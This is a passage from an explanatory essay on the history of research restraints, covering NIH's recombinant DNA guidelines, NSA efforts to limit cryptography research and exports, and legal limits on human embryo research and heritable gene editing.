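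Cline was punished much more heavily than the UCSF group, but he had also deceived patients and exposed them to radiation for a treatment with almost no chance of success. Cook-Deegan considers this far more serious than the breach of the recombinant DNA guidelines. The case also led NIH to tighten its oversight of gene therapy while it was loosening the rest of its oversight. In the mid-1980s its committee wrote more than a hundred questions for scientists who wanted to try gene therapy, and began reviewing their proposals in public. The first authorized transfer of genes into a patient took place in 1990.

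### What NIH exempted between 1978 and 1982

| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH exempted recombinant DNA kept outside any organism or virus, and combinations of DNA from certain species that exchange it naturally. It lowered containment for most work with viral DNA. |
| January 1980 | NIH allowed most K-12 experiments at P1, the level of an ordinary laboratory, if scientists registered them with their institution. |
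| July 1981 | NIH exempted most experiments in K-12 and in common laboratory yeast. |
| April 1982 | NIH removed its list of forbidden experiments, but kept special review for potent toxins, some kinds of drug resistance and the release of organisms into the environment. |

The burden of proof also shifted. The 1976 guidelines set precautions for experiments that nobody had shown to be dangerous, and a scientist who wanted to use fewer had to persuade NIH. Under the 1978 revision, anyone who wanted special precautions was expected to justify them. In February 1980 EMBO's committee called for "a radical simplification" that would separate the vast majority of experiments from the few where there was a scientific case for a significant hazard.

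US biotechnology policy later went further in the same direction. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* (Wolt and Wolf, 2018) quotes a 1992 federal policy stating that regulation should address risks that are "real and significant rather than hypothetical or remote". The undemonstrated risks in the Berg letter would probably not have met that test.

In 1980 and 1981 some of the people who had organized Asilomar wanted to abolish NIH's committee and make the guidelines voluntary. NIH relaxed the rules further but kept them compulsory for those who took its money, and they remain so today. An institution that receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee and apply the guidelines to all its research of this kind, even if a company pays for it. The NIH director must still approve certain experiments that would give microbes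 resistance to useful drugs. In 2013 NIH extended the guidelines to molecules made entirely by chemical synthesis.

### Was the caution justified?

Scientists have since done recombinant DNA experiments for decades without the disasters that some people feared in 1974, but that doesn't show that Berg and his colleagues were wrong to hesitate. As Walters points out in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the dangers of working with infectious microbes and tumour viruses were already well known. He estimates that the hesitation caused a delay of two or three years at most. That seems a reasonable time to spend finding out whether the experiments were safe, although patients waiting for a new drug might disagree. Stern notes that, even during the moratorium, scientists greatly improved their methods of reading and building DNA.

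The complaint that the rules were slow to change is more convincing. Because the 1976 guidelines had no clear process for revision, proposals to loosen them could look like attempts to break them. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, worried that NIH's committee was turning into a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

It is harder to show that the precautions worked. If K-12 was nearly harmless, the airlocks and weakened bacteria prevented very little, and the lack of accidents is almost no evidence of how well they would have contained a real hazard. The two known violations are not reassuring either, since one came to light through a journalist and the other through gossip. The rules did give scientists time to test their fears, and NIH responded to what they learned. Cook-Deegan calls this a remarkable success. He also suspects that Congress might have passed a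 stricter and less flexible law if it had heard about the UCSF breach in the spring of 1977, which would mean the success depended partly on the breach staying hidden.

Susan Wright gives more weight to interests. She describes an "American drive to reduce containment levels" for viral DNA, and notes that the organizers of the Ascot workshop did not officially invite Britain's regulatory committee. That committee included representatives of laboratory workers and the public, who might have asked different questions. NIH adopted most of the workshop's advice before the European polyoma test was complete.

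But interests alone do not explain which restrictions NIH kept. It continued to review experiments with toxins and drug resistance, where the hazard was easy to specify, and it refused to make the guidelines voluntary even when prominent scientists asked. In late 1978 it also added more members from outside science to its committee, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to please researchers. Competition probably brought about the first revision sooner than the evidence alone would have. But NIH had the results of both polyoma tests by the time it exempted most K-12 experiments in 1981.

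## Cryptography: voluntary review and export controls

While NIH was writing and relaxing its rules for biologists, the National Security Agency (NSA) was trying to restrain mathematicians and computer scientists. The NSA deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects those of the US government. Until about 1970, it did nearly all serious American work in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers.

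A cipher scrambles a message using a key, which is a secret number. In older ciphers the sender and receiver need the same key, so they have to share it safely before they can exchange messages. Governments could use couriers and vaults for this, but strangers communicating by computer could not. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if someone is eavesdropping.

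An example with small numbers shows how it works. Alice and Bob openly agree on 2 and 13. Alice secretly picks 5, works out 2⁵ = 32, divides by 13 and sends Bob the remainder, 6. Bob secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 13 and sends Alice the remainder, 3. Alice then raises Bob's 3 to the power of her secret 5, which gives 243. Bob raises Alice's 6 to the power of his secret 4, which gives 1,296. Each divides the result by 13 and gets the remainder 9, which is their key. The eavesdropper has seen 2, 13, 6 and 3, but not the secret numbers or the key. She could find them here by trial and error, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knew a practical way to find them.

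In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a related system, RSA. Each user publishes the product of two large prime numbers, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user. Only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt the message. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. The field is called public-key cryptography because users can publish the key used for encryption.

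The NSA regarded these ideas as classified, although the Stanford researchers had used no secret material. Three British government cryptographers had already made the same discoveries in secret, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the agency's history centre. An NSA memo of October 1976 concluded that the secret was out. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or notice weaknesses in the ones they had. It also worried that new theory might reveal weaknesses in American cipher equipment, which stayed in use for decades. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, wrote in 1979 that the "surest hardship" would be the growing education of the world at large.

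### Grants, a letter and secrecy orders

The NSA had no general authority over university research, but it could try to influence who got money. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), written for the National Academies, begins its account in 1975, when a researcher with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government funder of basic research, asked whether only the NSA could lawfully fund work on cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction. In the spring of 1977, two NSA representatives visited the NSF, which agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals but would not accept objections without reasons.

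The NSA's reviewers failed to flag the proposal that mattered most. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and a former NSA director, reports that the agency approved the grant Rivest later used to develop RSA. In an internal history, the agency's writers complained that Rivest's proposal was worded so generally that nobody had spotted the threat.

In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested that they apply to the agency for funding instead. Adleman protested because he feared that his work would be classified. The NSF gave him a grant that December, on condition that he show it any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT considered this wording unnecessary and objected to it, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Rivest received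 his grant, with different wording, in September 1981.

The best-known threat came in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer pointed out that the rules on arms exports covered cryptography, and suggested that the society and its authors could face prosecution. On his reading, printing a paper that foreigners could read might count as exporting a weapon. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

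Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who thought publication was legal. He said the university would defend Hellman if the government prosecuted him, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig had planned to present their own work, but on Schwartz's advice, and after talking to their families, they stood on the stage in October while Hellman presented it for them. The government took no action.

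Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director the day Meyer wrote his letter, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. But he had been urging the NSA to use the arms rules this way, and the agency was considering the idea.

Patent law gave the government a clearer power. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device designed by its professor George Davida. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device secret, under a 1951 law, or risk two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler received a similar order. After public protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978. Such orders were a limited restraint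 on research because they did not cover professors who published without applying for a patent.

### The voluntary review of 1981

Inman first wanted a law. His staff drafted a bill that would have let a board restrict cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for violators. Hellman compared the approach to the Atomic Energy Act. Congress and the Carter administration both wanted less Pentagon control over commerce, and the bill did not advance.

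Inman had also been visiting the researchers, and he learned at Berkeley and Stanford that they wanted to protect commercial computers, a problem the NSA had hardly considered. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

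The group considered making authors submit their papers and rejected the idea, partly because it could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. None of its members had sought a security clearance for the task. In 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary prior review, which worked as follows:

1. The NSA consulted technical societies and announced which topics it wanted to see.
2. Authors could send it a manuscript when they submitted the paper to a journal.
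3. The agency replied promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explained them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal could still publish whatever they liked.

The voluntary review of cryptography papers resembled Gregory Breit's wartime review of physics papers, except that an intelligence agency reviewed the papers and journals did not wait for its answer before publishing.

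Hellman voted for the plan. Davida, the only dissenter, opposed any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to support controls.

By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers, a respectable number for a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases were resolved. But the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before it could react. The worry was reasonable, since its own reviewers had failed to recognize the proposal that led to RSA.

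The review lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had thought the arrangement depended on a small field, a technically expert reviewer and few dangerous papers, and the field grew. Davida's fear about research papers did not come true, since the review never became compulsory. But anyone who wanted to send encryption software abroad already needed the government's permission.

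### Export controls and the length of a key

By 1981 a study for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had concluded that people other than soldiers and diplomats now had a major legitimate need for strong cryptography. Banks needed it to protect electronic payments, and companies needed it to protect trade secrets. The law still treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to export them.

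Officials paid particular attention to key length. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one by one. Limiting key length therefore let officials choose roughly how much computing power it would take to read a message.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard for unclassified data, had a 56-bit key. This was a compromise between IBM, which designed the cipher, and the NSA, which had pressed for 48 bits instead of 64. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was to protect companies and individuals from competitors, but not from a country that made a dedicated effort to break the cipher. In 1979, however, he had publicly called the claim that the agency tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false".

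In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve mass-market software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, while a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion. The extra 16 bits multiply the attacker's work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

By the late 1990s both lengths were too short. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying roughly a quarter of the possible keys. At that speed, trying every key would take the following times.

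| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | More than 100 billion billion years |

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to everyone else. Other companies avoided the expense of two versions by selling the weaker one everywhere, so export controls also left Americans with less protection.

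### Key escrow

The government also looked for a way to allow strong encryption but still read messages when it needed to. Under key escrow, a third party holds a copy of the user's key. The White House announced a key escrow plan on 16 April 1993. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (1994), a report from the computer science society ACM, quotes the announcement, which described the plan as a voluntary programme to improve telephone privacy while meeting the needs of law enforcement.

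The plan relied on what became known as the Clipper chip. Each chip had its own built-in key, which the government split into two parts, giving one to each of two federal agencies. Neither part was useful alone. The chip attached a block of data to each conversation, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could use that block and both parts of the key to decrypt the conversation.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a Clipper user could attach a fake block that the receiving chip would accept, and so have strong encryption that the police could not open. The chip checked the block with a number only 16 bits long, so a forger needed about 65,000 tries on average. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies opposed Clipper, few people bought the devices, and by 1996 the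 government had given up on the chip.

The US government kept trying to get access to encryption keys through the export rules. At the end of 1996, it moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a system for recovering users' keys. In September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke DES, the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products.

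### Why the controls ended

American controls could not stop foreigners from writing their own encryption software. By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not restrict printed books, so in 1997 his company published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt it. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that intangible things are far harder to govern than physical ones. By that reasoning, the weights of an AI model would be harder to control than the chips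 used to train it.

American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, but the size of the loss was uncertain. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost to the US economy at between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report that Congress had requested, the National Research Council cautioned that ending the controls would not by itself ensure foreign markets for American products, partly because customers take time to fit new products into existing systems.

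The same report still weakened the case for the controls. According to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, the panel found arms-control law inadequate for the security needs of an information society and wanted the government to relax the export rules. It thought 56-bit DES products should be easy to export. Most of the panel's members, unlike those of the 1981 study group, had security clearances, and the panel concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without secret information. That made it harder for officials to argue that critics would change their minds if they knew what the NSA knew.

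Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence under the export controls. He sued in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's help, arguing that source code is speech and that the licensing system unlawfully censored it before publication.

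Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and later ruled that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. In May 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel upheld her decision. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. The judges limited their ruling to source code and did not decide whether the Constitution protects the compiled version that a computer runs.

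The appeals court withdrew its *Bernstein* ruling in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, though people often cite the ruling as settling that code is free speech. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against the kind of work Bernstein was doing. In April 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules. Courts have therefore recognized code as speech, but that leaves open how far the government may regulate it.

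The White House announced in September 1999 that it would abandon most of the controls. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Programmers could post public source code on the internet if they notified the government.

The litigation probably influenced the timing and the lenient treatment of source code, but it cannot explain why the government also freed finished commercial products, which the appeals ruling did not cover. Commercial pressure is a better explanation. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives were sponsoring a bill to relax the controls. The United States also could not rely on its allies to maintain restrictions. In December 1998 it persuaded 32 other countries to control mass-market software with keys longer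 than 64 bits, but within months Germany had endorsed the free use of strong encryption and France was loosening its domestic limits. Even the NSA came to support looser export rules, a change that *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) dates to the late 1990s, when the part of the agency that protects communications was already working quietly to improve civilian security.

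### What the weak keys cost and what they bought

Weak "export-grade" ciphers remained in software after the law that produced them had ended, because programmers kept them so that new systems could communicate with old ones. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on the connection between a browser and a website. An attacker intercepting the connection could make it use an export-grade RSA key, even though both the browser and the website supported strong encryption. The key was 512 bits long, which is too short for RSA. RSA keys need to be much longer than DES keys because an attacker can factor the published number instead of trying every key. By 2015 factoring a 512-bit number took some hours and about $100 of rented computing. Roughly a third of secure websites were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's.

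Researchers found two more attacks on export-grade web encryption within about a year. In 2021 another team showed that GEA-1, a late-1990s cipher for mobile data, had a deliberate weakness that reduced its 64-bit key to about 40 bits of security. The European standards body responsible said it had followed export rules. Some recent phones still supported the cipher. Nobody has shown that criminals used these flaws on a large scale, so they may have led to few thefts, but engineers had to find and remove weaknesses that an earlier generation had deliberately added.

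Defenders of the controls reply that they kept much of the world's traffic readable to intelligence agencies for years longer. This is plausible because most people use whatever encryption their software provides, and the controls kept strong encryption out of much of that software, though a determined foreign government could still obtain it in the 1990s. The public cannot check how much the agencies gained, because what they read is secret.

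Inman's recollections only partly support the claim. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had projected, and that the harm to national security was smaller than he had feared. But he attributed this to a lack of demand, since few customers outside governments wanted strong systems even when they could buy them. If he is right, much of the traffic would have stayed readable without the controls. He also came to share Hellman's earlier worry about poorly protected companies, citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet. When asked whether he would make the same decisions again, Inman said he would instead have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

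## Human embryos: the 14-day limit and the bar on heritable editing

A government has a better chance of enforcing a limit on embryo research than one on encryption software, which anyone with a computer can write. Embryo researchers need donated eggs or embryos, which usually come from fertility clinics, and a government can license those clinics and inspect their records.

Many governments forbid scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Many also forbid heritable editing, which means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. No one is known to have broken the 14-day limit, and scientists who dislike it are trying to persuade legislators to change it. A Chinese scientist broke the bar on heritable editing in 2018, three years after leading researchers had called for restraint.

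### Why the Warnock committee chose day 14

In 1978 a woman in England gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body. Researchers could now study human embryos in a dish, and few countries had rules about it. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the 14-day limit to a US government report of 1979, whose advice never became American law.

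The limit is better known from Britain, where the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982 to lead an inquiry into IVF and embryo research. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, dates the key decision to a meeting of the inquiry's 16 members on 9 November 1983. The members based the limit on the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears about two weeks after fertilization and shows where the body's main axis will form. Until about then, an embryo can still split into identical twins, so it is unclear how many individuals it might become.

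The committee also considered when an embryo might feel pain, which is much later than day 14. It wanted to allow some research while giving the embryo some protection. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the committee did not claim that an embryo suddenly gains moral status on day 14.

Warnock had a practical reason for choosing a number of days instead of a stage of development. According to BioNews' *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, she thought a successful law had to be certain. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". An inspector can compare the date of fertilization with the date the laboratory destroyed the embryo, without judging what the embryo looked like or what the scientist intended. Compliance with the biological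 weapons treaty is far harder to check because it depends on the purpose of the work.

The biological argument for the limit is less clear-cut. BioNews' *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* calls twinning an odd basis for it, because an embryo that stays in a laboratory will never become an individual. The article also says that many people mistake the primitive streak for the start of the nervous system. The European Institute of Bioethics, a critic of looser limits, describes the streak as a precursor of the brain and spinal cord.

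The same institute notes that the compromise satisfied neither people who think an embryo deserves the same protection as any human being nor people who see it as a cluster of cells. Three members of Warnock's committee opposed all research on embryos. The limit survived anyway, probably because people could accept it without agreeing on what an embryo is.

### The 1990 Act

Warnock's report appeared in July 1984, but Parliament took six years to act on it. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body. That February the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research. The bill ran out of parliamentary time, but the vote showed scientists that Parliament might ban their whole field.

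According to an earlier paper from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, legislators eventually had to choose between prohibiting all embryo research and allowing it for certain purposes under certain conditions. They allowed it, by 364 votes to 193 in the Commons. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as present by the end of day 14 at the latest.

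The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the first body of its kind in the world according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*. A laboratory needs an HFEA licence for each research project, and the authority can inspect the laboratory's premises and records. Someone who keeps an embryo past the limit can go to prison for up to ten years. These rules apply to companies and private clinics as well as universities, so a researcher cannot avoid them by finding other funding.

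Other countries adopted the limit without this whole regulatory system. The Netherlands, Canada and Australia put 14 days into law. China put it into research guidelines in 2003, and American universities generally followed guidelines from scientific bodies. There is no binding international rule. Germany, Italy and Austria have stricter laws on embryo research, so the 14-day limit was never a worldwide consensus.

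### When laboratories reached the limit

For more than 30 years the limit hardly restricted research. When Warnock's committee chose it, scientists could not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days. An embryo normally begins to implant in the womb about a week after fertilization, and nobody had found a good substitute for the womb.

In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University let human embryos attach to the bottom of a dish, where the embryos continued to organize themselves without any tissue from a mother. BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* reported that they developed for up to 13 days. Both teams stopped before the limit. The Cambridge team was legally required to stop, but no US federal law required the Rockefeller team to do so. The Rockefeller team's decision is some evidence that a guideline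 can hold even when it starts to restrict research, although a group that ignored it would have risked its reputation and perhaps its chance to publish.

It is hard to know how long those embryos would have lasted. In 2019 two Chinese teams kept monkey embryos alive for 20 days, which suggests that scientists could keep human embryos alive longer too. Nobody could have broken the 14-day limit before 2016, so it has been tested for only about ten years, and the earlier lack of violations shows very little about its strength.

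In May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional society, revised its guidelines to remove the prohibition on growing human embryos beyond 14 days. It did not set a new limit. The society asked national academies, funders and regulators to discuss the subject with the public. If a country's public supported longer experiments and its laws allowed them, specialist reviewers could consider them case by case.

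The change mattered more in places that relied on guidelines than in Britain or the Netherlands, where statutes set the limit and remained in force. Scientists had followed their own rule for decades when they could not yet grow embryos long enough to break it, and their society relaxed it within five years of the first experiments that came close to the limit. The decision may still have been right, since scientists could now learn something from studying older embryos.

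### The case for 28 days

Between day 14 and about day 28, an embryo starts to form its basic tissues and early organs. Researchers can sometimes study later stages using tissue donated after a miscarriage or an abortion, but they rarely have tissue from these two weeks. Scientists call this gap the "black box" of human development. They hope studying it will help explain miscarriages, heart defects and conditions such as spina bifida. A 28-day limit would let them study embryos up to the point where donated tissue becomes available.

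Williams and Johnson examined the arguments for keeping the 14-day limit, found none convincing, and proposed a new objective limit. Critics reply that scientists have barely begun to study the second week of development, which they could not observe before 2016. An embryo in a dish may also develop differently from one in a womb, so scientists might learn less from older embryos than supporters of longer experiments expect. In 2017 the Nuffield Council held a workshop and found little reason to expect rapid progress from longer experiments.

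Researchers can partly replace embryos with embryo models, which they grow from stem cells without using an egg or sperm. The models imitate some features of an early embryo, but researchers have to compare them with real embryos to find out how accurate they are. As the models improve, it will also become harder to explain why the law should protect an embryo but not a very close copy.

Moving the limit once might make it harder to defend the next time. Supporters of 14 days could point to the formation of an individual, whereas the case for 28 days depends mainly on what scientists want to learn and where else they can get tissue. By 28 days the heart has started beating, which may matter to the public even though the embryo cannot feel anything. A new limit would still be easy to check, so the main objection is that people might not trust it to last.

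### Britain and the Netherlands, 2025–2026

Britain's regulator, the HFEA, now wants the law changed to extend the limit to 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA considered the case at a meeting in November 2024 and concluded that there was evidence of support. In 2025 an international group of scientists published a plan in *Nature* for moving to 28 days.

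Limited evidence suggests that the public supports extending the 14-day limit. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* describes a dialogue in which most participants supported some extension or change, provided that the new rules were robust and respected the embryo. However, a research programme on human development helped to organize the dialogue, and participants who hear from scientists about the possible benefits may become more favourable than people who have never discussed the subject.

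Danielle Hamm, the Nuffield Council's director, has warned that Britain risks "falling behind" if its rules do not keep up with the science, according to BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*. European biologists made a similar argument about recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began its own review in early 2025. Its *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced a meeting of more than 100 people from across the country. The council planned to publish its final report in autumn 2026, and said it wanted to give the government evidence about the options rather than campaign for one. In early December 2026 the 14-day limit was still in force, and only Parliament can change it.

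The Dutch debate has moved faster on whether to extend the 14-day limit. In October 2023 the country's Health Council recommended a 28-day limit, and the health ministry passed the advice to parliament in a letter, *Evaluatie Embryowet* (2023). Two years later the government had still not decided. State Secretary Judith Tielen explained in a written exchange with the MP Rosanne Hertzberger, *Vragen van het lid Hertzberger* (2025), that the cabinet was only a caretaker.

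Two liberal Dutch parties, D66 and the VVD, proposed letting scientists create embryos for research. The law had allowed scientists to use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which are too old to show what happens just after fertilization. The lower house approved the bill in December 2025 by 90 votes to 59. The Senate passed it on 10 November 2026 by 38 to 35, as reported in EFE's *Países Bajos aprueba la creación de embriones humanos para la investigación científica* (2026).

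The new Dutch law keeps the 14-day limit and forbids placing the research embryos in a womb. According to Infostart's *A holland parlament jóváhagyta az emberi embriók kutatási célú létrehozását* (2026), every project needs approval from a central committee, which judges whether the research is scientifically justified and proportionate. Blaze Media's *The Netherlands may soon create human beings* (2026), which strongly opposes the law, reports that it was still waiting for royal assent on 1 December.

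The ban that this law removes was officially temporary when the Dutch parliament adopted it in 2002, but it lasted more than two decades. Ending it depended on a majority in parliament rather than on answering a scientific question. In March 2026 the health minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that a separate bill would apply the 14-day limit to embryo-like structures. The Netherlands may therefore apply the limit to these structures before it decides whether to lengthen it.

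### The American funding limits

Unlike Britain, Congress restricted what federal money could pay for and mostly left private research alone. Since 1980, a legal requirement for approval by the defunct Ethics Advisory Board had blocked federal funding. Congress removed the requirement in 1993, and an NIH panel then recommended funding embryo research. President Clinton accepted most of the panel's advice but refused to pay for creating embryos solely for research.

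The money never arrived, because Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. In 1996 they added the Dickey Amendment to an annual spending bill. The amendment forbids federal funding for creating embryos for research and for research that destroys embryos. Kheriaty notes in *On Embryo-Destructive Research* that Congress has renewed it every year since. He opposes public funding for this research, but his account of the law matches the public record.

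In 1998 scientists at the University of Wisconsin used private money to obtain stem cells from human embryos. These cells can become any kind of cell in the body, so many researchers wanted to use them to study and treat disease. Obtaining the cells destroyed the embryo, but a laboratory could then grow them indefinitely as a "line". The Clinton administration's lawyers concluded that the amendment barred federal money for destroying the embryo but not for later research on the line.

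President George W. Bush accepted that reading but limited federal funding to research on lines that already existed on 9 August 2001, so that the funding would not encourage anyone to destroy more embryos. More than 60 lines qualified at first, but only about 21 proved usable. In March 2009 President Obama removed the cut-off date, and NIH then began to fund research on newer lines from leftover IVF embryos, if the donors had agreed. The Dickey Amendment remained, so obtaining the cells still required non-federal money. NIH has more recently asked the public whether it should continue funding such research.

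A privately funded American laboratory could create, grow and destroy embryos without a federal licence, unless state law forbade it. Universities with both federal and private funding sometimes bought duplicate equipment to avoid using federally funded microscopes on unapproved stem-cell lines. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research.

Critics often said that the Bush policy was driving scientists abroad. The best-known example is Roger Pedersen, a stem-cell researcher who left the University of California, San Francisco for Cambridge in 2001. His move shows that the worry had some basis, but it does not show that many scientists left.

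In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern compared the number of American papers that built on early stem-cell discoveries with the number expected without the policy. American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, but most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003. The gap then shrank, mainly because of researchers at leading universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners.

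These findings support a weaker version of the critics' claim. The policy probably slowed American research for a few years and pushed some of it into foreign collaborations, but a count of papers doesn't measure how many people emigrated. Patents held by the University of Wisconsin's foundation also made the work harder in the United States, so the funding rules may not explain the whole shortfall. The wealthiest institutions could replace federal money more easily than the others, so the funding condition restrained their scientists less.

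### The 2015 calls for restraint on heritable editing

Scientists had been able to add genes to human cells since the 1980s, but they had little control over where the new DNA went. In 2012, researchers adapted a bacterial defence against viruses into CRISPR–Cas9, a system that lets scientists choose where to cut DNA. They make a short piece of RNA that matches the chosen stretch of DNA, and it guides the protein Cas9 there to make the cut. The cell then repairs the cut, which may disable a gene or let scientists insert a new sequence.

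The method can go wrong if the guide also attaches to a similar sequence elsewhere, so that Cas9 cuts the wrong place. Even a cut in the right place can have unexpected effects, because one stretch of DNA may have several functions. A mistake in editing a patient's blood cells affects only that patient, but if an edited embryo becomes a baby, the change may be in every cell and pass to later generations.

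Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, describes how 18 people met in Napa, California, in January 2015 to discuss heritable editing. Within three months, two groups had published appeals. The group that published in *Science*, which included David Baltimore and Paul Berg, took Asilomar as a model. It wanted to "strongly discourage" attempts to make edited babies while encouraging laboratory research on the method's safety and accuracy. The group that published in *Nature* went further and asked scientists not to edit the DNA of human reproductive cells at all.

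Edward Lanphier, the lead author in *Nature*, ran a company developing gene editing for patients' non-reproductive cells. He and his colleagues worried that a scandal over gene-edited babies would damage that work. Companies like his had a commercial reason to support the restraint, which did not cover anything they planned to sell.

In April 2015 scientists in Guangzhou reported that they had edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Few of the embryos had the intended change, and the team found many unwanted cuts in the DNA. That December the organizers of an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until the safety problems were resolved and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They did not explain who would decide whether society agreed. In February 2016 Britain's regulator allowed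 a laboratory in London to edit embryos for research, but the scientists could not implant them or grow them beyond 14 days.

Guttinger argues that the Asilomar model could not work for heritable editing. Biologists in the 1970s could study recombinant bacteria inside secure laboratories and relax the rules as they learned more. Nobody can safely find out how an edited embryo will develop into an adult, because the experiment requires creating a person. Animal studies and tests on early embryos can reveal some risks, but not how a particular change will affect someone at 50.

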